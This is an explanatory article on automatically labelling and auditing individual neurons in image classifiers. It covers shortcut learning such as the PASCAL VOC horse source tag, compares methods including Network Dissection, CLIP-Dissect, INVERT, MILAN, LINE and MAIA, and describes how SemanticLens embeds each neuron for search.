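# Automated testing of every neuron in a vision model against human-understandable concepts

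## Neurons, concepts and the argument for testing every part of a model

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as "ox", "steel drum" or "melanoma". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of thousands of small numerical units called neurons, arranged in layers. An optimisation procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules these neurons follow, adjusting them until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of training images. The finished classifier therefore comes with no documentation of what each neuron does.

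Researchers have since built software meant to supply the documentation afterwards. It labels each neuron with a word or short phrase for what activates it ("striped texture", "dog snout") and estimates how much the neuron contributes to a given decision. Some systems then audit the classifier by comparing the labels and contributions with a written list of what it ought to rely on. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, mainly at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, presented a system that does all of this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). In one test, they checked a skin-cancer classifier against the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma.

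Labels of this kind name concepts, where a concept is any property of images that people can put a name to.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on images held back from training. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) showed the limits of this measure in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, which examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older kind of model built on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses.

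The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a model's output score among the input pixels, to see which part of each picture had produced the answer "horse". The neural network relied on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector model relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. When the researchers cut the tag away, the Fisher-vector model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

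Test accuracy could not reveal this, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and carried the same tags. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's creators had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, and neither organisers nor participants noticed the tags for many years. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) repeated the experiment with the neural network VGG16 and found that the watermark on a horse picture also contributed to that network's answer.

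*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general phenomenon its usual name, shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. Many researchers also call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the questioner's face. The source tag is an example of a spurious concept, which occurs with a class in the training data but should not be used to identify it.

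### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes the numbers that earlier neurons produce, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the notation of Lapuschkin and colleagues:

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ are the incoming numbers, $w_{ij}$ the weights, $b_j$ the constant and $\rho$ the function. A common choice for $\rho$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The weights and the constant are learned during training. The output $a_j$ is the neuron's activation for that image.

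In a convolutional network, a neuron applies the same weights to every small window of its input. This produces a grid of numbers, high where the neuron's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. In the last stage of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, the grid is 7 by 7 for an image of the standard size. The grid is called a channel, and researchers who label neurons usually treat one channel as one neuron. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023), for instance, averages each channel over its positions, leaving one number per image.

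A vision transformer instead cuts the image into tiles and turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then mix information between tokens, and its fully connected layers apply the weighted-sum formula to each token separately. A neuron here is one position in those lists. Its activation for an image is either its average over the tokens or its value in one extra token that summarises the picture. In the vision transformers that Dreyer and colleagues studied, no ReLU precedes the final layer, so an activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and either extreme might carry a meaning. They therefore counted each position as two neurons and collected the images with the highest activations for one and the lowest for the other.

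A single activation value, such as 3.7, can be interpreted only by comparing it with the same neuron's activations on other images. The set of images that researchers use for this comparison is called the probing dataset. It can be an existing collection, such as the two that Dreyer and colleagues used. One was ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.28 million training and 50,000 validation images. The other was ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions. The choice of dataset limits what researchers can find. If no picture in the set contains a ruler, they can't use it to discover that a neuron responds to rulers.

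Researchers can also build a probing dataset to answer one question. Bykov and colleagues wanted to know which neurons detect watermarks. They took 998 ImageNet pictures and made a second copy of each with a random string of seven characters laid over it, once in Chinese, once in Latin letters, once in Hindi and once in digits. For every neuron they computed $A$, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked picture activates it more than a randomly chosen clean one (statisticians call this the AUC). A value of 0.5 means that the neuron does not distinguish the two groups. A value near 0 is as telling as a value near 1, since it belongs to a neuron that watermarks reliably switch off, so the measure of sensitivity was

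$$d = \max(A, 1-A)$$

They ran 20 networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet. In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 output neurons, one for each class, were sensitive to Chinese characters. Several networks also had neurons in the layer before the output with $d$ above 0.95. The classes most sensitive to the other scripts were ones where writing is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket". For Chinese characters, the affected classes included "carton", "monitor", "broom" and "apron", which have no such connection with text. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that some ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry Chinese watermarks. A neuron that detects writing may therefore be proper evidence for one class and a defect in another, so a tester needs to know which class the neuron serves and what that class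 ought to depend on.

### Images and words in one space

Bykov and colleagues knew in advance which concept they were looking for. Naming an arbitrary neuron requires a way to compare pictures with words, and most recent methods use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP contains two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space shared by both networks. The embeddings of a photograph of a zebra and the words "a photo of a zebra" should be close together.

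Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $x$ and $y$:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\langle x, y\rangle}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths as vectors, so the result depends only on their directions and lies between −1 and 1. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0.

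OpenAI's researchers trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, as they report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. The two networks embed all the images and all the texts, and the procedure computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives an $N \times N$ table. $N$ entries belong to true pairs and the other $N^2 - N$ to mismatches. Training then adjusts both networks to raise the first group and lower the second. For image $i$ with embedding $u_i$, and texts with embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the quantity to minimise is, in the form that *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives,

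$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s(u_i, v_k)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text among the $N$ candidates. The number $\tau$, also learned during training, controls how heavily an incorrect text counts when it scores almost as high as the correct one. A matching term compares each text with the $N$ images in the same way.

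CLIP learns only from the pairing of images with text. It is given no definition of a stripe, so closeness in its space reflects how people on the internet describe pictures. CLIP also has weaknesses. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for altering what image models represent, reports that a word laid over a photograph can significantly reduce the accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP. However, the benchmark's designers had added such watermarks during training to make the classifiers more sensitive to them.

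### The argument from aeroplane parts

Dreyer and colleagues argue for examining a network neuron by neuron by comparing neural networks with aeroplanes. Engineers build an aeroplane step by step from parts with known functions, such as wings and wheels, so they can reason about the safety of the whole from what they know about the parts. In its announcement of the article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Fraunhofer HHI (2025) gave the example of the Airbus A340-600, which has over four million parts whose function and reliability engineers must understand and document. Optimisation, by contrast, produces a neural network all at once and leaves no description of what any neuron is for. Dreyer and colleagues call the difference in confidence between the two kinds of system a "trust gap", and they want to narrow it by describing what neurons are for.

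They also hope this would help developers meet legal requirements for transparency and conformity assessment, and they cite the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The relevant parts are not yet in force. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses listed in the law, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products already covered by other EU safety rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names medical devices in the second group, so the later date is the relevant one for diagnostic software. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards explaining how to comply, and it concerns quality management. It is therefore still unclear whether an audit of neurons will count as evidence of compliance.

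Dreyer and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a numbered argument, but it needs four premises:

1. **Neurons carry meanings that people can name.** For a given neuron there is some concept whose presence in an image activates it. This is a claim about the network and would be true or false even if nobody looked. A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is the obvious way for it to fail.
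2. **Software can assign those meanings automatically and correctly.** SemanticLens collects the image crops that activate a neuron most strongly, embeds them with a model such as CLIP, and looks for the nearest phrase in a prepared list.
3. **Software can measure each neuron's contribution to a decision.** The measure is the neuron's relevance, the share of a particular output that a method attributes to it. A network may contain a watermark neuron that plays no part in recognising horses.
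4. **Comparing meanings and contributions with a written specification shows whether the model decides for acceptable reasons.** For the class "ox", the authors' specification lists curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body as valid, and palm trees and watermarks as spurious.

If all four premises hold, a tester could check a classifier part by part and reject it for relying on a source tag, even if its test accuracy were perfect. The fourth premise depends on the other three, but the third does not depend on the first two, since a method can attribute relevance to a neuron that nobody has named.

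Older audits, such as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), search the network's activations for a concept that the tester already suspects. Dreyer and colleagues object that this leaves the rest of the network unexamined. The horse case supports their objection, because nobody was going to test for source tags before someone had noticed them. An inventory of every neuron would at least show the tester which influential neurons match none of the listed concepts.

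### Why people cannot do this by hand

The last stage of ResNet50 alone has 2,048 neurons. A computer can easily calculate their activations on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, about 102 million in total. The slow step is looking at the images that activate each neuron most strongly and deciding what they have in common. At one minute per neuron, a person would need 34 hours for this layer, and would have to start again whenever the developers retrained the network.

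People also overlook things. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps of relevant pixels for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by eye and found nothing odd in how their neural network recognised aeroplanes. When they used software to group the maps by similarity, one group stood out, and it showed that the network was using the borders of the photographs as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so the preparation step had filled in the borders, mostly with plain blue around aeroplanes. The network's output changed markedly when the researchers filled the borders in another way.

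Researchers had also found some watermark-detecting neurons in earlier networks, but "more or less by chance", as Dreyer and colleagues put it.

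## How a neuron is given a label automatically

The second premise of the argument for testing a model part by part is that software can label neurons correctly. The published methods define a label in different ways. Network Dissection uses the annotated concept that occupies the parts of the images where the neuron activates. CLIP-Dissect uses the entry in a word list that CLIP matches most closely with the images that activate the neuron. MILAN uses a phrase that a captioning model writes about those images. The methods also require different materials, and each fails on some neurons that a person could describe.

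### Matching activations with annotated pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first method for labelling individual neurons automatically. The method needs images that people have already labelled with the concepts they show. The researchers assembled such a collection, Broden, from five existing datasets. It covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most concepts come with masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the concept, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts towards "cat", "leg" and "black".

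To label neuron $k$, the software goes through these steps:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and keeps the neuron's full grid of activations, without averaging it.
2. It finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of all the numbers in these grids exceed.
3. It enlarges each grid to the size of its image by interpolation and marks every pixel whose value reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels form the neuron's own mask, $M_k(x)$.
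4. It compares this mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$.
5. It assigns the concept with the best score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

The score is intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels that both masks cover, divided by the number that at least one of them covers, with both counts summed over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

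Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or ten million pixels. The threshold leaves about 50,000 pixels in the neuron's mask. The "dog snout" masks cover 30,000 pixels, of which 20,000 are also in the neuron's mask, so the IoU is 20,000 / (50,000 + 30,000 − 20,000), or 0.33. The "grass" masks cover a million pixels, of which 25,000 are in the neuron's mask. This overlap is larger than the one for snouts, but the IoU is only 25,000 / 1,025,000, or 0.02. The neuron gets the label "dog snout", and "grass" falls below the cutoff.

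A neuron cannot score well on a concept that fills a large part of the dataset, however reliably it detects that concept, because the threshold fixes the size of the neuron's mask in advance. In the same example, even if all 50,000 of the neuron's pixels lay on grass, its IoU for "grass" would be at most 0.05. The cutoff of 0.04 is a convention. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed how many neurons received labels but left the ranking of the networks stable. That stability was enough for their purpose of comparing networks, but it does not help a tester decide whether a particular label is right.

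They also used the method to check whether it makes sense to label single neurons. They took the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier they had trained to recognise places, and replaced the layer's 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures were a rotation of the original layer, so no information was lost and a later layer could undo the change exactly. The software found 80% fewer distinct concepts in the mixtures than in the original neurons. It should have found about as many if concepts were spread evenly over all possible mixtures. Individual neurons in that layer therefore line up with nameable concepts far better than arbitrary mixtures do, which supports the argument's first premise for the layer as a whole, though not for every neuron in it.

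Network Dissection can only use labels for concepts that people have annotated in its dataset, Broden. If a neuron responds to something absent from Broden, the method either leaves it unlabeled or gives it the best match available. Adding a concept means paying people to outline it in many images. The method also needs a spatial grid of activations, which limits the neurons it can label. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron labels, describes both Network Dissection and its extension to logical formulas as applicable mainly to convolutional neurons.

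### Logical formulas

A neuron may respond to several concepts on the list that share a property the list has no word for. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore allows labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes had the Network Dissection label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 by joining "bullring" with "pitch", "volleyball court", "baseball field", "tennis court" and others, and excluding "football field". The neuron detects sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the single concept that overlapped best with its activations.

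The 1,105 concepts in the probing dataset can form more than a billion formulas of three concepts, so the software cannot try them all and uses beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats these two steps until the formulas reach the maximum length. Across the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some increase was inevitable, since a search that allows ten concepts also allows one. The scores hardly improved beyond ten concepts.

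A formula can fit a neuron without making its meaning clear. One label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but Broden does not annotate those, so a person had to look at the images to find the connection. When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand, they judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. The software writes both kinds as lists joined by OR, so a tester cannot tell from the formula alone whether a neuron has one meaning or several.

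Beam search discards most candidates early, so it may miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a search that uses an exact breakdown of the IoU to rule out whole groups of formulas without scoring each one. The threshold also restricts the label to a neuron's highest activations. If a neuron responds most strongly to one thing and moderately to another, a label based on the top 0.5% would mention only the first. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) instead divides the activations into several ranges by clustering and searches for a formula for each range.

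### Labels for whole images

Outlining objects pixel by pixel is expensive, but many datasets already record which class each picture belongs to. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, use this cheaper information in a method called INVERT. It averages the neuron's grid into one activation per image and asks how well this number separates the images that have a concept from those that do not. The measure is the AUC, which also served in the search for watermark neurons described above:

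$$d(f,c)=\frac{\#\{(x,y): c(x)=0,\ c(y)=1,\ f(x)<f(y)\}}{N_0\,N_1}$$

Here $f$ is the neuron's activation, and $c$ equals 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest. $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the sizes of these two groups. Suppose three zebra pictures have activations of 5, 4 and 1, and two other pictures have 3 and 0. The zebra picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs that match a zebra picture with a non-zebra picture, so the AUC is 0.83.

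INVERT's main experiments used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The vocabulary was the 1,000 ImageNet classes plus 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from the lexical database WordNet. INVERT also builds AND, OR and NOT formulas by beam search. It needs only one number per image, so it works on vision transformers as well as convolutional networks.

Without a minimum coverage requirement, the search tends to return narrow labels. For one ResNet-18 neuron, the best formula of three concepts was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 and applied to 0.3% of the images. When the researchers required a label that covered at least 1%, the search returned a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82. Both labels are reasonable descriptions of the neuron, and the minimum coverage the user sets determines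 which one the search returns.

INVERT also reports a p-value, the probability of an AUC at least this far from 0.5 if the neuron were equally active with and without the concept. For one vision-transformer neuron, an unsuitable label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels INVERT chose all had p-values below 0.005. A p-value below 0.05 is weaker evidence when software has picked the label from a long list, because a neuron that responded at random would meet that threshold for about 74 of the 1,473 concepts on average.

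Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, tried to enlarge the vocabulary of possible labels while still using logic to choose among them. Their software receives images that activate a neuron, images that do not, and a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. A reasoning program then searches for a class description that fits the first set of images and excludes the second. It scores each description by the share of all the images that the description classifies correctly. A person can check every step of this reasoning, which is not possible when another neural network produces the label. However, the images are linked to the hierarchy only through the objects that human annotators listed, so the program can move from "door" to a broader class but cannot find a texture or colour that nobody wrote down.

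### CLIP as the annotator

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for human annotations. The method takes the network, any collection of images, labeled or not, and any list of words, even one unrelated to the images. Most of the paper's experiments used the 20,000 most common English words.

CLIP first embeds every image and every word. The software multiplies each image embedding $I_i$ with each word embedding $T_j$ to obtain a table, the concept-activation matrix:

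$$P_{i,j} = I_i\cdot T_j$$

Each column of this table contains CLIP's scores for how well one word matches each image in the dataset. The software then runs the same images through the network being tested and records the neuron's average activation for each image. It labels the neuron with the word whose column best matches these activations.

The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how the software measures agreement between a neuron and a concept. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output neurons of ResNet50, whose correct labels are the names of the classes. The software labeled 95% of them correctly using soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI), the measure they adopted, but only 15.9% using cosine similarity. Cosine similarity probably performs badly because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron.

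Pointwise mutual information compares how well a word fits one neuron's images with how well it fits images in general. For a word $t$ and the set $B_k$ of images that show neuron $k$'s concept, the weighted version is

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t,k)=\log p(t\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. Without that term, a word such as "photo", which fits every picture, could become the label for every neuron.

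To calculate the first term, the software turns each row of the table into probabilities, so that $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP would choose the word $t$ for image $x$ from the whole list. The probability for the set is the product over its images. But nobody knows how many images belong in $B_k$, and the right number may differ from neuron to neuron. SoftWPMI therefore gives each image a probability of membership $w_k(x)$. It is 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, falls in a straight line to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. If memberships are independent, the expected value of the product leads to

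$$\mathrm{sim}(t,k)=\sum_x\log\big(1+w_k(x)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\big)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

An image outside the top hundred contributes $\log 1$, which is 0. An image with a membership of 0.97 and no connection with the word contributes $\log 0.03$, or about −3.5, which is the minimum for that membership. With fixed membership, $\log p(t\mid x)$ has no lower limit, so one image could rule out a word that fits all the others. To estimate $p(t)$, the software computes the same product for every neuron in the layer and takes the average. A neuron's label therefore depends slightly on the other neurons in the layer, because a word that fits half of them scores lower for each one.

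The method labelled five layers of ResNet50 in just under four minutes on one graphics processor, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. The user chooses the vocabulary and can change it by editing a text file. This choice can lead to misleading labels, because the software can only return words on the list. Dalal and colleagues note that a list of common English words is too coarse for a specialised field such as medical diagnosis.

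The images matter less than they do for Network Dissection, where the IoU is always zero for a concept that no picture contains. Oikarinen and Weng labelled output neurons with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that includes no dogs or birds. Their method still found the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. Apparently, the pictures that came closest to activating a heron neuron were also the ones that CLIP placed closest to the word "heron". A tester can therefore sometimes identify a neuron's concept without pictures of it, although the method failed on more than half of these neurons.

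CLIP-Dissect is weaker on simple visual properties. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it labelled a neuron "zebra" that was probably detecting stripes. It labelled another "underwater" when "blue" would have been more accurate, and it missed that a third responded to white backgrounds. CLIP learned from captions, and people who caption a picture of a zebra seldom mention its stripes. According to the CLIP-Dissect paper, the method also may not work in fields that CLIP handles poorly, such as astronomical images.

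### Descriptions in free text

MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022), writes a phrase for each neuron instead of choosing a word from a list. Relations are hard to express with a word list, such as the one in the paper's opening example, where a neuron is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby.

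The method starts from the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where the activation is high. To collect examples of how people describe such sets, the researchers showed the marked images for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each neuron, three workers described what the marked regions had in common, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. One model learned from these to estimate $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the set $E$ with the phrase $d$. Another learned to estimate $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use the phrase for a neuron regardless of its images.

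MILAN then scores phrases with weighted pointwise mutual information, as CLIP-Dissect does, but uses these trained models instead of CLIP's probabilities. The second term lowers the scores of phrases such as "objects", which are true of almost every set. At full weight it also penalised ordinary words such as "the" and produced clumsy English, so the researchers reduced its weight, $\lambda$, to 0.2. MILAN collects 50 phrases that are probable under the first model and returns the one with the best score.

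MILAN's vocabulary comes from the workers who wrote its training descriptions. It can combine their words in new ways, and it produced labels as specific as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". It can be badly wrong about things its training did not cover, and it described brass instruments as noodle dishes. In other cases its labels were vague ("similar color patterns") or described the surroundings of the marked region instead of the region itself.

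Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, avoid this training stage by combining models that already exist. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, has three steps:

1. **Enlarging the image set.** The software takes the images that activate the neuron most, cuts out the regions where the activation is high, and adds these crops to the probing dataset. The strongest images can now be whole pictures or details.
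2. **Proposing descriptions.** BLIP, a captioning model, writes a caption for each of the strongest images. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo then reads the captions and proposes five descriptions of what most of them share.
3. **Choosing the best by score.** The image generator Stable Diffusion draws ten new pictures for each description. The software runs all 50 through the network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the neuron.

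The score for description $j$ has two factors:

$$\mathrm{score}_j=(N-\mathrm{Rank}(R_j))\cdot E_j$$

$N$ is the number of descriptions. $R_j$ is the average of the squared ranks of a description's five best-ranked pictures. $\mathrm{Rank}(R_j)$ is the place of that average among those of all the descriptions, lowest first. $E_j$ is the average CLIP similarity between the generated pictures and the neuron's strongest real images. In an invented example, pictures of a "swimming shark" take ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and pictures of "blue water" take 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The averages of the squared ranks are 20.6 and 56.4. If these are the two lowest averages, the first factors are 4 and 3, counting places from 1. With similarities of 0.70 and 0.75, "swimming shark" scores 2.80 and "blue water" scores 2.25, even though the pictures of water look slightly more like the real images.

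The new pictures are meant to separate a neuron's concept from things that merely accompany it in the probing dataset. If every shark in the dataset is under water, the real images cannot show whether the neuron responds to the shark or the water. But the generator was also trained on photographs, and it may put every shark under water too. The words now come from the captioner and the language model, and what those models tend to describe limits what the method can express. If the captioner never mentions how a photograph is lit, its captions will not suggest lighting as an explanation for a neuron.

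### Methods that test their own guesses

Describe-and-Dissect generates candidate labels once and then tests them. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) repeats the two stages in a loop, so that each result can influence the next candidate. The loop starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet classes, made up of the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. A small language model uses the list to propose a new concept. After "strawberry" and "cherry", it might propose "red fruit". An image generator then produces five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept based on the three best, and the software returns the highest-scoring entry.

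In one example, the first label was "pool table", but the loop then found that pictures of weightlifting activated the neuron more. On average, about a quarter of LINE's labels were concepts missing from the predefined vocabularies. LINE scores labels by average activation because the AUC often reached its maximum, which gave the language model no basis for choosing between good guesses. Average activation favours the concept that produces the largest response, so a LINE label describes what activates a neuron most strongly and may leave out what activates it weakly.

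MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, appeared in 2024 and leaves more of the process to the software. As Dreyer and colleagues describe it, a user asks a vision-language model, for example, what a certain neuron in layer 5 encodes. The model then forms hypotheses and tests them with a set of tools until it has an answer.

*AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a compact version of the agent, reproduces the instructions given to the model. The model writes short programs that can fetch the neuron's strongest real images, generate new images from text, edit existing images according to an instruction, and run any image through the network. Running an image returns the activations and a map of where in the image they occur. The instructions recommend small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and tell the model to revise its hypotheses after seeing the results.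 If the model has not finished after 25 rounds, the software prompts it to conclude. The model's final output is a description and a short label.

The agent can use any label that its vision-language model can put into words. Its findings depend on which experiments the model proposes and how faithfully the editing tool carries them out. Zaigrajew and colleagues criticise such agents as complex, less interpretable workflows built from models with billions of parameters. A tester who doubts a label from INVERT can recompute one number, whereas checking an agent's label requires reading through a series of experiments and judging whether they justify the conclusion.

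*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that builds on MAIA's tools. MAIA used a version of GPT-4 and had to fit each experiment into a single function. SAIA can write several blocks of code per experiment, reuse earlier results, and run on more recent models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its tools include one that summarises what a set of images has in common and one that describes regions of high activation.

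### A hard case: noses and eyes

Dreyer and colleagues give an example useful for comparing all these methods. Suppose one neuron detects noses and another detects eyes. Their activations will be very similar on photographs of human faces, since nearly every face shows both, but a good method should still give them different labels.

INVERT has the least chance of telling apart concepts that appear together. If noses and eyes always appear in the same pictures, "nose" and "eyes" have the same AUC for every neuron, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Only pictures that show one without the other, such as a close-up of an eye, can break the tie.

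CLIP-Dissect has almost the same difficulty. It reduces each neuron to one average activation per image, so the two neurons produce nearly identical lists, and the software will probably give them the same word, perhaps "face". Oikarinen and Weng say the main limitation of their method compared with earlier work is that it ignores position. A longer word list does not help, because averaging has already removed the information that would distinguish the neurons.

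Network Dissection keeps the grid of activations, so if the dataset has masks for noses and eyes, the nose neuron's mask should overlap with noses and the eye neuron's with eyes. How well this works depends on the grid's resolution. In the last stage of ResNet50, each cell of the 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The nose and eyes fall into different cells in a portrait, but in a group photograph a whole face may fit into one cell, and the enlarged mask will then cover the whole face.

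MILAN also works with marked regions and could label one neuron "noses" and the other "eyes", but its known tendency to describe the surroundings would make both labels "faces". Describe-and-Dissect's crops help because they may contain a nose and little else. Its final step helps less, because an image generator given the prompt "a nose" may well draw a face with eyes. LINE has the same problem because it scores every concept on generated pictures.

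Another remedy is to collect images that look similar to the ones that activate the neuron most but barely activate it themselves. FALCON, a 2023 method that Bai and colleagues discuss, does this and also crops the most activating images. For the nose neuron, the similar images might include faces with a scarf over the nose, which would count against "eyes" as a label. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) examines whether newer vision-language models produce better labels when the prompt includes such contrasting examples, and whether the approach also works for photographs of skin lesions.

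Even a perfect activation map does not fully show what a neuron detects, because the evidence for a high activation at one position may lie elsewhere in the part of the image that feeds into that position. The neuron for grass near animals is active on the grass, so its mask covers grass and Network Dissection would have good reason to label it "grass", but the neuron also needs the animal to be there. Similarly, a neuron that is active over the nose could in principle depend on the two eyes above it.

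Editing the picture can show directly which part the neuron needs. An agent such as MAIA can remove the eyes from a portrait, leave the nose unchanged, and run both versions through the network. If the activation stays high, the neuron does not need the eyes. The agent can then remove only the nose and compare again. Of these methods, only MAIA and SAIA can edit one part of a picture and keep the rest while they search for a label. They will do so only if the model proposes that experiment, and an editing tool that also alters the skin or the lighting would spoil the comparison. SemanticLens uses less computation by cropping each image to the part that matters for the neuron before CLIP embeds it.

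## SemanticLens: every neuron as a point in a searchable space

Cropping is one of four steps SemanticLens uses to turn a neuron into a list of numbers. Once every neuron in a network has such a list, a tester can search the network like a database, typing in "watermark" to find the neurons whose activating images most resemble watermarks. Testers can also use these lists to label neurons and compare two networks. Dreyer and colleagues described the method in a January 2025 preprint, seven months before the journal article. The preprint's main example is ResNet50v2, a version of ResNet50 that was trained longer on ImageNet and has higher test accuracy.

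### From activating images to one vector

For each neuron, the software does the following:

1. It runs the test images through the network, averages the neuron's grid of activations into one number per image, and keeps the 30 images with the highest numbers.
2. It crops each of these images to the region that drives the neuron.
3. It embeds the crops with a foundation model, a large pretrained model that other software can build on. For ImageNet classifiers this was Mobile-CLIP, a compact relative of CLIP.
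4. It averages the 30 embeddings.

In symbols, let $\mathcal{E}_k$ be the set of crops for neuron $k$ (its concept examples) and $\mathcal{F}(x)$ the foundation model's embedding of crop $x$. The neuron's own embedding is then

$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}_k}\mathcal{F}(x)$$

The software finds the region for step 2 with Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which takes the highest value in the neuron's grid and passes it backwards through the network until every input pixel has a share of it, much as layer-wise relevance propagation did with the score for "horse". The software blurs the resulting map and crops the image, keeping every pixel whose share exceeds 1% of the largest. This cutoff is so low that a few weakly contributing pixels near the edge can leave the crop almost as large as the original image. Dreyer and colleagues also black out the unimportant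 pixels inside each crop in their figures, but they don't do this before embedding, because the foundation model may not have been trained on partly blackened pictures.

CRP traces a neuron's activation back to its causes in the image, so for the neuron that is active on grass only when an animal stands nearby, the crop should include the animal if it contributes to the activation. CRP did not yet work for vision transformers. For those, the researchers enlarged the grid of token activations and cropped to the area where activation was high, which could include the grass but leave out the animal.

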